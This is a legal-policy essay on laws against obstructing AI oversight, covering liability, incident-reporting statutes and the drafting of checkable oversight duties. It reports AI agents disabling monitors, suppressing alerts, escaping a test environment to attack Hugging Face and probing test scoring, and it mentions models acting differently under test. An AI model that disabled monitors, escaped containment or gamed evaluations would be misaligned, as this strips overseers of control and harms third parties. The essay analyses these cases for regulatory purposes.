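Sanchirico mainly objects that such penalties can provoke more evasion. A company that deletes its logs despite a ban has a new reason to hide the deletion, perhaps by editing the list of administrator actions. If the law punishes that too, the company has a reason to hide the editing. Sanchirico gives the example of the investment bank Morgan Stanley, which resisted a court order to produce emails in a fraud case. When the court ordered it to produce documents about its resistance, it failed to hand over 125 of them.

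Setting the same penalty for every layer of concealment does not solve the problem. In Sanchirico's example, the penalty for any cover-up rises from $400,000 to $1 million. An offender could spend another $1,000 to hide an earlier cover-up, which would reduce the chance of being punished for it by two percentage points but add one point to the chance of being punished for the new one.

Under the old penalty, each percentage point is worth $4,000, so the extra effort brings a benefit of $8,000 and a cost of $4,000. Under the new penalty, each point is worth $10,000, so the benefit is $20,000 and the cost is $10,000. The higher penalty therefore makes the second cover-up more attractive, raising its net benefit from $4,000 to $10,000 before subtracting the $1,000 spent.

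Lawmakers would struggle to punish each new layer of obstruction more severely than the last, because investigators could hardly tell a third layer from a fifth. Sanchirico finds that American sentencing guidelines tend to punish later layers less.

Sanchirico does not want to abolish penalties for evasion. He accepts that they help deter the original offence and may reduce first cover-ups enough to reduce later ones too. His concern is with offenders who go ahead anyway. Other economic models also give lawmakers little reason to drop the penalties. In *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, Tabbach argues that evasion can benefit society because its cost to offenders can partly replace more expensive punishments such as prison. He adds that punishing evasion may still be desirable. In *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, Langlais finds that the highest possible fine is efficient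 if offenders' efforts to avoid detection respond more to the frequency of punishment than to its severity.

These models mostly treat evasion as a waste of resources that also weakens deterrence. Obstructing AI oversight can be worse. A vendor that deletes a hospital's error log hides its own failures and leaves staff unable to notice that the system is putting patients at risk. Sanchirico mentions that some ways of avoiding detection, such as harming witnesses, are also wrongs in themselves. Disabling a stop control can be one of these, and there would be good reason to forbid it even if it concealed nothing.

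Sanchirico would rely more on making evasion less productive. For example, prosecutors can offer deals that encourage conspirators to keep their own copies of documents, so that destroying the originals achieves less. Similarly, an AI system could send each log entry to the customer immediately. In the table above, a backup copy reduced the necessary penalty from $45 million to $10 million. Backups and a ban therefore work well together, since a moderate penalty can be enough when the company gains little by deleting logs.

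### Penalties in contracts

Customers could try to protect oversight through contracts instead of waiting for a statute. A hospital might require its vendor to pay a large sum if the human backup for an AI system does not work. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) formally models how large a sum courts would enforce. The model covers payments agreed between businesses, not public fines.

In the model, a useful promise has to satisfy three conditions:

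- It must be large enough to compensate the customer on average, even though the customer cannot always prove that the vendor failed. If the customer can prove it 80% of the time, the sum must be at least 1.25 times the value at stake (1 ÷ 0.8).
- It must be small enough for the vendor to pay.
- It must be small enough for a court to enforce. English courts reject a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects.

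Failure is harder to prove if the AI system and the tool that checks it use the same underlying model, because they may make the same mistakes. If the chance of proving failure falls to 60%, the promise must be worth about 1.67 times the value at stake.

The reasoning that sets the size of an enforceable penalty is partly circular. In Bauer's model, courts allow a penalty larger than compensation only if they recognise working human backup as an interest worth protecting. But that interest exists only if customers can distinguish vendors that have real backup from those that merely claim it, which depends on whether vendors can make large, enforceable promises.

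A market can therefore settle into one of two stable states. Either courts enforce only ordinary compensation and customers cannot reliably identify good vendors, or courts enforce larger sums that let good vendors stand out. In Bauer's figures for England, the dividing line is 1.77 times the customer's loss. If insurers withdraw cover for long enough, vendors can no longer back large promises, and the market may fall into the first state and stay there even after insurance returns.

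The model is speculative. Bauer chose the figures to fit legal sources and earlier work instead of estimating them from market data, and knows of no court that has recognised this interest. Bauer also runs a compliance firm. But it is reasonable to conclude that customers can't rely on contracts alone to deter obstruction, because the sum needed to deter hidden tampering may be more than a court will enforce. A legislature can set a penalty directly, although public fines must usually be proportionate too.

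### Duplication and vagueness

Much obstruction is already illegal, so a separate ban may seem redundant. A provider that removes the override from a high-risk system will breach Article 14 of the EU's AI Act once that provision applies. In the United States, a company that destroys logs to frustrate a federal investigation commits a crime. Another offence could let regulators punish the same act twice.

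A separate ban on obstruction adds least for companies that already have detailed oversight duties. It adds more when the person obstructing oversight is an employee or contractor, or when the deception affects only a customer's reviewers and no official investigation. The legislature could prevent double punishment by requiring regulators to choose between the ban and the oversight duties when they punish the same conduct.

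Vagueness is a harder problem. The article *Good Faith and Law Evasion* describes a dilemma: narrow rules need frequent and costly updates and can lag behind new forms of evasion, while broad standards give officials too much discretion and lead to undeserved sanctions. For example, a ban on deleting logs would miss a vendor that kept every entry but changed the format so that the customer's software could no longer read the logs. A ban on "weakening oversight" would cover the vendor but might also cover a manager who set a tight quota in good faith.

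The prohibition could use broad verbs only for technical controls and records, where tampering tends to leave evidence. Excessive workloads would fall under the duty to support overseers. Some managers who made review almost impossible would then escape the prohibition, but that seems better than treating every staffing dispute as obstruction.

### Security fixes, privacy and research

An engineer may have a good reason to disable an oversight mechanism. Suppose an engineer at a hospital's vendor learns at two in the morning that hackers can use the vendor's remote stop control to shut down patient monitoring. The safest response may be to disconnect the control immediately and tell the hospital to use the manual switch. If she fears prosecution, she might wait for a lawyer while the hospital remains exposed.

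A ban on obstructing oversight can also conflict with privacy rules, since removing names from a log or restricting access to it can make the log less useful to reviewers. The ban can conflict with research that requires switching off a monitor on a test copy of a model, too.

The FRONTIER Act accommodates some of these interests. Its ban on knowingly false statements in developers' published reports exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The largest developers may impose security and confidentiality rules on assessors, but only rules narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The assessor must then disclose any material limit on its access. Published assessments may omit personal information but must describe and justify the omissions.

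These exceptions cover statements and access to information, so they would not by themselves protect the engineer who disconnects the stop control. A ban on obstruction would need its own exceptions for urgent repairs and genuine tests, and without them the objection is a good reason to reject the ban.

### Oversight mechanisms that do not work

A ban on obstruction could protect a control that does no good. Bauer notes that the AI Act requires overseers to have a real ability to correct the system, but that outsiders can mostly see only procedures, such as whether the company appointed and trained someone. Bauer cites a study in which 40 clinicians used AI to help diagnose knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with the AI's help. Protecting their power to reject the AI's advice would not have made them use that power better.

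A rigid ban on obstructing oversight could prevent improvements. Suppose an insurer discovers that its reviewers click through a confirmation screen in two seconds. It wants to remove the screen and have a specialist examine 50 randomly chosen files a day. This might catch more errors, but a cautious lawyer could advise the insurer to keep the screen because removing it would disable an oversight mechanism.

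Replacing a poor oversight mechanism with a better one is not obstruction, and the law should state this clearly. The insurer could test both methods before switching. The law should also give companies a way to get approval to replace a mechanism that it specifically requires. The oversight duty would then govern whether the new method works well enough.

### Abusive overseers

The people who control an AI system may misuse their power. A benefits manager might, for example, keep reversing the system's approvals for applicants with foreign names. A colleague who removed her permission to override decisions would, on a literal reading of the ban, have disabled an oversight mechanism. But punishing him would be absurd if other competent staff could still correct the system. The ban should protect the office's ability to override decisions without guaranteeing that power to any particular person.

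Governments can misuse oversight too. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used export control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. According to Bullock, Anthropic in practice had to withdraw the model from the public entirely. He leaves open whether the decision was justified, but objects that the government relied on improvised and possibly unlawful powers and gave the company no due process. If a ban on obstruction covered government oversight, officials might accuse a company of violating it by resisting an order like this.

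A ban should therefore protect only lawful oversight, and nobody should be liable for challenging an order in court. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer challenging a final emergency order must still obey it unless the court suspends it. A developer sued for disobeying the order cannot defend itself by arguing that the order was invalid, and has to make that argument in a separate case.

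This makes sense for a dangerous model, which could do great damage during a legal dispute. But it is fair only if the company can get a decision quickly. The bill requires the court to set a schedule within ten days of the company's challenge and to move as fast as possible. While an order is still provisional, however, the company can ordinarily seek relief only from the Secretary.

### The three rules compared

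The table below compares the three kinds of rule, using the hospital software as an example. An oversight duty here means a duty to build, staff or use an oversight mechanism.

| | General safety duty | Oversight duty | Ban on obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the regulator prove? | The risk was higher than the law allows | A required control, person or procedure was missing or inadequate | Someone blocked, disabled, weakened or falsified a protected mechanism, with any intent or carelessness the law requires |
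| Who is bound? | Usually the company that develops, supplies or uses the system | The provider, deployer or developer, depending on the law | Potentially anyone, including employees, contractors and outsiders |
| What defence exists? | The precautions were reasonable, or the benefits outweighed the risks | The measures met the standard, or the duty belonged to someone else | The mechanism was not protected, or an exception applied, such as one for an urgent repair or a genuine test |
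| What would the case be about if an engineer switched off the record of nurses' overrides? | Whether patients faced too much risk without the record | Whether staff could still oversee the software effectively | Whether the law protected the record and the engineer had an excuse for switching it off |

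## What happens when the AI system itself obstructs oversight?

An AI system cannot be fined or prosecuted, so when it disables the software that monitors it, liability has to fall on a person or company. Establishing that liability is difficult because many offences require a guilty mind, such as intention or recklessness, and courts look for one only in people and the organisations they run.

Suppose a developer uses an AI agent to manage its overnight computing jobs. One night the jobs run short of memory, so the agent stops the largest running program, which happens to be the monitor that records what agents do. A ban like Vietnam's could apply to an engineer who stopped the monitor, if the law protected that monitor. But no person made this decision, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the company obstructed oversight through its agent, or carelessly gave the agent the power to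 do so.

The gap is widest in laws that require intent. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mostly punishes people who intentionally or knowingly access a computer without permission. If an agent breaks into a system that nobody at the company meant it to enter, prosecutors will struggle to find anyone who had the required intent.

Civil law attributes a system's conduct to a company more readily. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously, though the company can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

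New York leaves more room for argument. Its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* preserves a large developer's right to assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from an incident. A developer could try to argue that its model's unpredictable behaviour was such a factor. The Act doesn't rule out that argument, though the clause doesn't make it a good one.

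### Five ways to make a company answer

A duty to prevent obstruction applies before anything goes wrong. In the example, it might require the developer to run the monitor where agents have no permission to stop it. An inspector could check those permissions without determining why the agent acted. But lawmakers cannot list every way an agent might interfere with a monitor, so they would probably require "reasonable" prevention, and people would again dispute how much precaution is enough.

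Under negligence law, a company must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm. The claimant usually needs to show only that the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. A developer whose agents had already stopped other programs would struggle to argue that the next case was unforeseeable. However, a negligence claim normally requires damage, so nobody could sue over the overnight agent.

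Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. The common law has long applied this rule to people who keep wild animals, on the view that anyone who keeps a tiger should pay for the harm it does if it escapes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers compensate people injured by a defect. It would not cover an agent that a developer uses only in-house, and, like negligence, it requires damage. A legislature could instead fine a developer every time its agent disabled a required monitor, however careful the developer had been, but that would give the developer a strong reason not to report such incidents.

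Neither a duty to report nor a power to order a shutdown depends on anyone being to blame. The duty can therefore cover near misses like the overnight agent, and officials can stop a dangerous system before deciding who was at fault.

| Route | What triggers it | Result for the overnight agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent | An inadequate safeguard | Possible breach, because the agent had permission to stop the monitor | Hard to specify every safeguard in advance |
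| Negligence | Careless conduct that causes foreseeable damage | No claim without damage | Comes after the harm |
| Strict liability | Damage, whatever care the company took | No claim without damage | May exceed what the company can pay |
| Duty to report | An event that fits the legal definition | A report, if the definition covers it | Depends on the company noticing |
| Shutdown order | An incident or an imminent danger | Possible restriction of the agent | Officials must first learn of the problem |

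A developer that has reported an agent disabling a monitor can't plausibly argue that the next such case was unforeseeable. The report therefore strengthens any later negligence claim against the developer, which helps victims but discourages reporting.

### What the state laws count as an incident

American legislators have relied mainly on reporting requirements. California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (law firm alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its duties on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later (Davis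 Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

All three use nearly the same definition of a "critical safety incident". In the copy of SB 53 held by a database of AI laws, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it covers:

- access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, without authorisation and resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
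- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The overnight agent fits none of these because it hurt nobody and stopped the monitor openly. The developer would not have to report this even if the monitor stayed off for a month.

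Suppose the agent had also edited a status page to show the monitor still running. That looks like a deceptive technique, but the developer would have to report it only if it demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. These laws, like the FRONTIER Act, define catastrophe by mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, also notes that this threshold is high. The deception must also be "against the frontier developer," so the fourth item would not apply if the developer sold the agent to a bank and the agent hid its actions only from the bank's monitor.

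California's legislature narrowed the third item late in the process. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a commentary from the time, attributes the requirement of death or bodily injury to new amendments. The change spares companies from reporting trivial failures, but it also exempts serious ones that injured nobody.

### Broader definitions in the federal bills

The July text of the FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement. In the U.S. House version, any "loss of control" of a frontier model is a critical safety incident. Neither the bill nor the state laws define that phrase. Developers might therefore disagree about whether they had lost control if an agent stopped the monitor but an engineer could restart it in the morning.

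In the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the AI Kill Switch Act, the clause on interference with a lawful shutdown instruction names no actor, so it applies whether an employee, an intruder or the AI system itself interferes. But the clause requires an instruction, and none exists if an agent disables the stop control before anyone tries to use it.

The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" probably fills that gap, because it mentions subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. However, the definition lists this only as an example of pursuing an unintended goal, and the overnight agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, which was to finish the jobs. A company could therefore argue that the definition doesn't cover an agent that pursues its assigned goal by unintended means. The better reading is that the listed examples count, since Congress would otherwise have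 had little reason to list them.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in September 2025. The bill avoids the problem by listing unintended goals and subverted oversight as separate alternatives. It also defines "scheming behavior" as an AI system's behaviour to deceive its designers or operators, including by hiding its true capabilities or trying to subvert oversight or shutdown mechanisms. Even an attempt counts as an "adverse AI incident".

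These terms set out what the Department of Energy is to look for in a federal testing programme, which developers of advanced systems would have to join before release. They would not trigger any report, which makes the bill's breadth more tolerable. The bill treats any deviation from operators' rules as a loss of control, so a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when its operator allows three would qualify. A testing programme could record such cases as data, but a duty to report every one would overwhelm the agency.

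MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a commentary from a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, supports the bill but objects that it requires no disclosure before training or internal use. The Secretary of Energy could request information from a developer that has begun training, but would have to know to ask.

Most of these definitions use words that normally describe people, such as "deceive" and "conceal", and the Kill Switch Act refers to concealing an "intention". If an agent's summary of its work leaves out what happened to the monitor, investigators may not be able to tell whether the agent hid it or just wrote a poor summary. They could check whether the omission recurs when the agent repeats the task, or whether its recorded reasoning mentions avoiding detection. They would not need to determine this if the definition depended on the effect,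 such as whether a monitor stopped recording.

### What each law excludes as testing

Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and lawmakers do not want a report every time it occurs. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act therefore exclude deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exclusion applies only to the item on deception, and only when the test was looking for deception. It would not apply if a model deceived its developer during a test of its chemistry knowledge.

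The Kill Switch Act's exclusion is broader because it covers "other structured testing" as well as red-teaming. The bill requires a controlled environment only for red-teaming, so a developer could argue that a test was still structured after its controls failed. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has no exclusion because its purpose is to collect test results.

| | Is injury or damage necessary? | Would it cover an agent that openly disables a monitor? | Excluded as testing | Deadline for reporting |
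|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Yes, except for deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | No, unless someone is hurt | Evaluations designed to elicit the deception | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Not for loss of control | Possibly | Evaluations designed to elicit the deception | 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not for interference, concealment or loss of control | Probably, if the bill covers the system | All red-teaming and other structured testing | 15 days |
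| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | No | Yes | Nothing | None |

The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act also set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### A reportable incident is not an offence

A developer that reports an incident on time has complied with the duty to report, no matter how badly its model behaved. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first failure to report and up to $3 million for each later one. The duty covers all frontier developers, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones, so a smaller developer might face no penalty for failing to report.

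It is unclear what happens after a report. LawAI points out that California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and may never reach the public. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law and requires only an anonymised annual summary, starting in January 2027. The office must review each report, but the reporting provisions do not let it order a developer to fix anything.

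The state laws contain something close to a duty to prevent obstruction. Large developers must comply with the safety frameworks they publish, which must describe how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same words. A developer that promised to run its monitors where its agents couldn't access them, and then didn't, would break the law. But developers write their own frameworks, and a violation would be much harder to prove against one that promised only to "consider appropriate monitoring".

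### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment that should have isolated them from the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI later acknowledged that its models had also compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure.

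The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers. The independent evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Neither account suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack.

This may not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53, the only one of these laws in force at the time. It caused no known death or injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so it could qualify only under the law's deception provision. The exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception probably would not apply, because the test measured hacking ability. But a regulator would have to show that the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI itself and that their conduct demonstrated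 a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and both points are arguable. A law on catastrophic AI risk should leave less doubt about whether it covers hundreds of agents attacking another company.

The FRONTIER Act would have covered the attack much more clearly, as a loss of control. Its 72-hour period would have begun only when OpenAI had enough information to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days after it happened.

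### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither requires the state to show what the agents intended.

The complaint rejects "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", treating the agents' conduct as the company's own. The legal claims rest on allegations about human decisions. OpenAI allegedly used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and told the public that it tested models under strict control with constant oversight.

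That last allegation may be the easiest to prove, because Bonta can compare the company's assurances with its practice without settling how much precaution a frontier developer must take. The nuisance claim is more ambitious, because he must connect the testing to a right that the public shares. He argues in the complaint that a future loss of control could put any computer connected to the internet at risk.

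OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports another allegation, that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

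The complaint also accuses OpenAI itself of obstruction, alleging that it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and had published detailed technical and independent reports. He added that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

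The state seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 incidents would cost $400,000 in total, a small sum for OpenAI. Counting each misled customer could produce a far larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a court order requiring it to change its practices. The order probably matters most, because it could impose a duty to prevent losses of control, which SB 53 largely leaves to developers.

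### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. On 4 December, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as December.

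The Next Web reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act does not apply because it exempts research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they reach the market or enter service. The argument is serious because the models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental.

The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory, which poorly describes an accidental escape, even one that led to an attack with real-world effects. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. If everything before release were exempt, the word "development" would have very little effect.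 The companies could reply that it covers only the development of models that later reach the market. If they are right, the Act is weakest during testing, when developers may have removed a model's safeguards on purpose.

### Designing agents to follow the law

All the routes so far apply to the company. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should also design AI agents themselves to obey the law and refuse illegal instructions, even from the people the agents work for.

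O'Keefe and colleagues worry about agents that are loyal and nothing else, which they call "AI henchmen". An employee whose boss tells her to shred evidence may refuse because she thinks it wrong or fears prison. An agent trained only to carry out instructions has no such reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law give agents duties without giving them rights or making them legal persons. A court could then find that an agent's conduct broke the law even though no human had a guilty mind, and people or companies would still bear the consequences.

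A specific ban on obstruction suits this proposal better than a general safety duty does. An agent doesn't have to judge how much risk is acceptable to follow an instruction never to disable a monitor. With that instruction, the overnight agent would have had to stop some other program or let the jobs fail.

The Kill Switch Act protects only a "lawful" instruction to shut down, so an agent that judges legality might conclude that an order was unlawful and treat that as permission to resist. Under the safer design, the agent may decline to do something it considers illegal, but it never interferes with anyone who is stopping it, and a court decides afterwards whether the stop was lawful.

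A more basic objection is that agents must learn to follow the law through the same imperfect training that shapes the rest of their behavior. OpenAI did not want its agents to leave their test environment, and they left anyway. A legal duty to build law-following agents would give developers a goal, but regulators would still need evidence that the training had worked, and some models behave differently when tested.

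### Developers' own behaviour rules

Leading developers already publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models gives very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Claude may disagree with an instruction and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage, try to escape monitoring, or resist shutdown. This is close to the distinction between refusing an instruction and resisting oversight.

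OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar aim. Earlier versions told models not to treat avoiding shutdown or retraining as a goal in itself. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) describes an October revision that organises the guidance around five values. Under this revision, models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. OpenAI also removed much detailed guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. That may help in situations nobody foresaw, but an outsider can check compliance with a specific prohibition more easily than with a value.

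These documents are not laws, and a model's departure from them does not by itself put its developer in breach of anything. They could still matter in court if a company advertised its rules as a description of how its models behave while knowing otherwise, because a regulator could call that statement misleading. The documents also may not cover the models where they matter most. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not some specialised ones, and California alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it experiments with models.

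### Whether reporting duties discourage companies from looking

A company can report only what it notices. If each discovery starts a legal deadline and may become evidence, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to monitor less. OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents is now one of the most damaging facts in the lawsuit's complaint, so another developer might decide not to count its own incidents.

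All three state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, which helps a little by protecting a company's reputation. But California lets its attorney general pass reports to other agencies, and the reporting provisions don't guarantee leniency. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would at least consider voluntary disclosure when setting a fine.

Ignorance is also risky for a company because outsiders may notice an incident first. Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI did. The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act let members of the public report incidents, so a company that stopped monitoring its agent could learn of the agent's conduct from a regulator. That is less likely when an agent disables a monitor inside the company and no outsider is affected. The only reliable solution in such cases is to require monitoring as well as reporting, so that failing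 to monitor is itself a violation.

Regulators will also need to know how much activity each developer reviewed to interpret its incident count. Suppose two developers' agents misbehave equally often. One developer reviews all of its agents' activity and reports 80 incidents, while the other reviews a twentieth and reports four. The second appears 20 times safer. Unless each report includes the share of activity reviewed, the annual summaries that the state laws require could reward developers for reviewing less.

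## How could the requirement be written so that it can be checked?

Undefined terms in the laws make it harder for regulators to compare developers' incident counts, and "effective human oversight" causes similar trouble. Suppose a lender uses an AI system to recommend which loan applications to refuse, and gives each reviewer 400 recommended refusals in an eight-hour day, or at most 72 seconds per file. The lender can say that the reviewer is free to reverse any recommendation. An auditor may think 72 seconds is far too short, but he can't show that it falls below the standard because "effective" doesn't specify one.

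Better drafting won't make a tired reviewer attentive. It can let an auditor establish who had to do what, and whether they did it.

### One duty at a time

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into single duties. It looks in each sentence for a condition, a subject, a verb such as "shall", an action and any constraint on the action. It found 111 candidates and kept 87, dropping sentences that impose no duty of their own on companies, such as permissions and introductions to lists. Most of the 87 require a company to run a process or produce a document, and only a minority directly address a risk specific to AI.

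A requirement is easier to check if it states who must do what, and when. "Before the lender sends a refusal, a reviewer shall open the file and decide the application" contains a condition, a subject and two actions, whereas "effective oversight" contains no observable action. If a requirement doesn't name its subject, readers may have to look for it elsewhere. Article 9 of the Act, for example, states that a risk management system "shall be established", and the reader learns only from Article 16 that the provider must do it.

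*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the Act's requirements to checks. It distinguishes controls, which concern procedures and safeguards, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. Its seven checks for human oversight include confirming that an operator can take over at any time and that tamper-evident logs record the system's actions. The paper classes all seven as controls, although its checks for robustness include tests such as simulated attacks.

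An auditor who used only the oversight list might well pass the lender, because its override works and it has a log. The auditor could flag the 72 seconds under the item on whether operators are able to supervise the system, but only if there were some way to decide how much time is enough.

### Mechanisms and people

A statute could require each company to keep a register of its oversight mechanisms, and set a minimum list of what the register must include, because it can't name every control in every lender's software. A lender's register would cover the screen that shows the applicant's file, the control that reverses a recommendation, the control that pauses the model, the alerts about unusual refusal rates and the decision log. Staff would then know in advance what they must not switch off. Vietnam's reference to mechanisms "as prescribed in this Law" leaves this uncertain.

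*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, usefully defines a controllable system as one that can show its state to whoever controls it and can accept and carry out their instructions. A register that listed only buttons would therefore be incomplete, because the reviewer cannot sensibly reverse a refusal if her screen hides the applicant's income.

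Because the company writes the register, a lender that wants to be free to change its alerts may leave them out. The minimum list limits this, and the law could also treat a mechanism as registered if the company has relied on it to show compliance.

The register should list, by role, who may use each mechanism. The reviewer assigned to a file could reverse the recommendation, and a duty manager, with a deputy, could pause the model. Naming an individual would leave nobody authorised to act when that person is away, and would give the lender a convenient person to blame. The register should also avoid the ISO/IEC term "controller", whose definition covers "another external agent" as well as a human, so a second program could fill the role.

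It also matters what the person can do. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, separate three roles, which would look like this at the lender:

- In trivial monitoring, the reviewer can stop a refusal from going out but cannot put another decision in its place.
- In an endpoint action, the model does its work and she then chooses between approval and refusal.
- In an involved interaction, she might correct a wrong income figure, have the model recalculate, and question the new result.

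Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, but argue that making such arrangements easier to explain makes responsibility harder to attribute. For small loans, an endpoint action is probably enough if the reviewer can also ask the applicant for missing information. A clause that required only "the ability to intervene" would let the lender choose trivial monitoring, the cheapest option.

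### Time limits and the safe state

A reversal is useful only if it takes effect before the refusal does, so the lender should hold every refusal until a reviewer has decided on the file. The lender must also be able to pause the model quickly. A lender with ten reviewers handles 4,000 files a day, or 500 an hour. If the pause control takes 30 minutes to work, another 250 faulty recommendations could reach reviewers who have little time to notice the fault. If the requirement sets a five-minute limit for the pause to take effect, an auditor can check it with a stopwatch.

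Five minutes would be too slow for a system that blocks card payments. The law could make the provider state a time limit for each system and show that the limit is shorter than the time it takes for serious harm to become hard to reverse. Providers will be tempted to state a generous limit, so a regulator would need the power to reject it.

Some systems act too fast for people to intervene in time. Baum and colleagues would set an agent's limits and escalation conditions in advance. Their approach suggests a different clause for such systems, requiring them to hold their own actions when they reach a stated condition. The lender's system, for example, could hold all refusals if the day's refusal rate rose ten percentage points above the previous month's. If the lender set the threshold too low, staff would get used to false alarms and start dismissing them.

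A legal definition of a safe state needs to state whose harm counts. ISO/IEC define a safe state as one that "does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". Their specification gives the example of an AI system that wrongly predicts that a loan applicant will not repay and blocks the loan. The system has failed, but under this definition it has not necessarily entered an unsafe state. The definition may suit an engineer who wants to know whether the system is under control, but the applicant has still suffered the harm that oversight is supposed to prevent.

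For the lender, a safe state could mean that the model issues no recommendations, the lender sends no refusals based on its earlier ones, and staff decide the waiting applications without it. The definition also needs to limit how long applicants wait. If careful review takes six minutes per file, ten reviewers each spending seven hours a day on it can decide 700 files a day, while 4,000 arrive. After two days 6,600 people are waiting, and managers will be under pressure to restart the model before anyone has found the fault.

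The specification's rule that uncertain states count as unsafe is worth copying unchanged. If nobody can confirm that the pause command reached the model, the lender should assume the model is still running.

### The reviewer's time and authority

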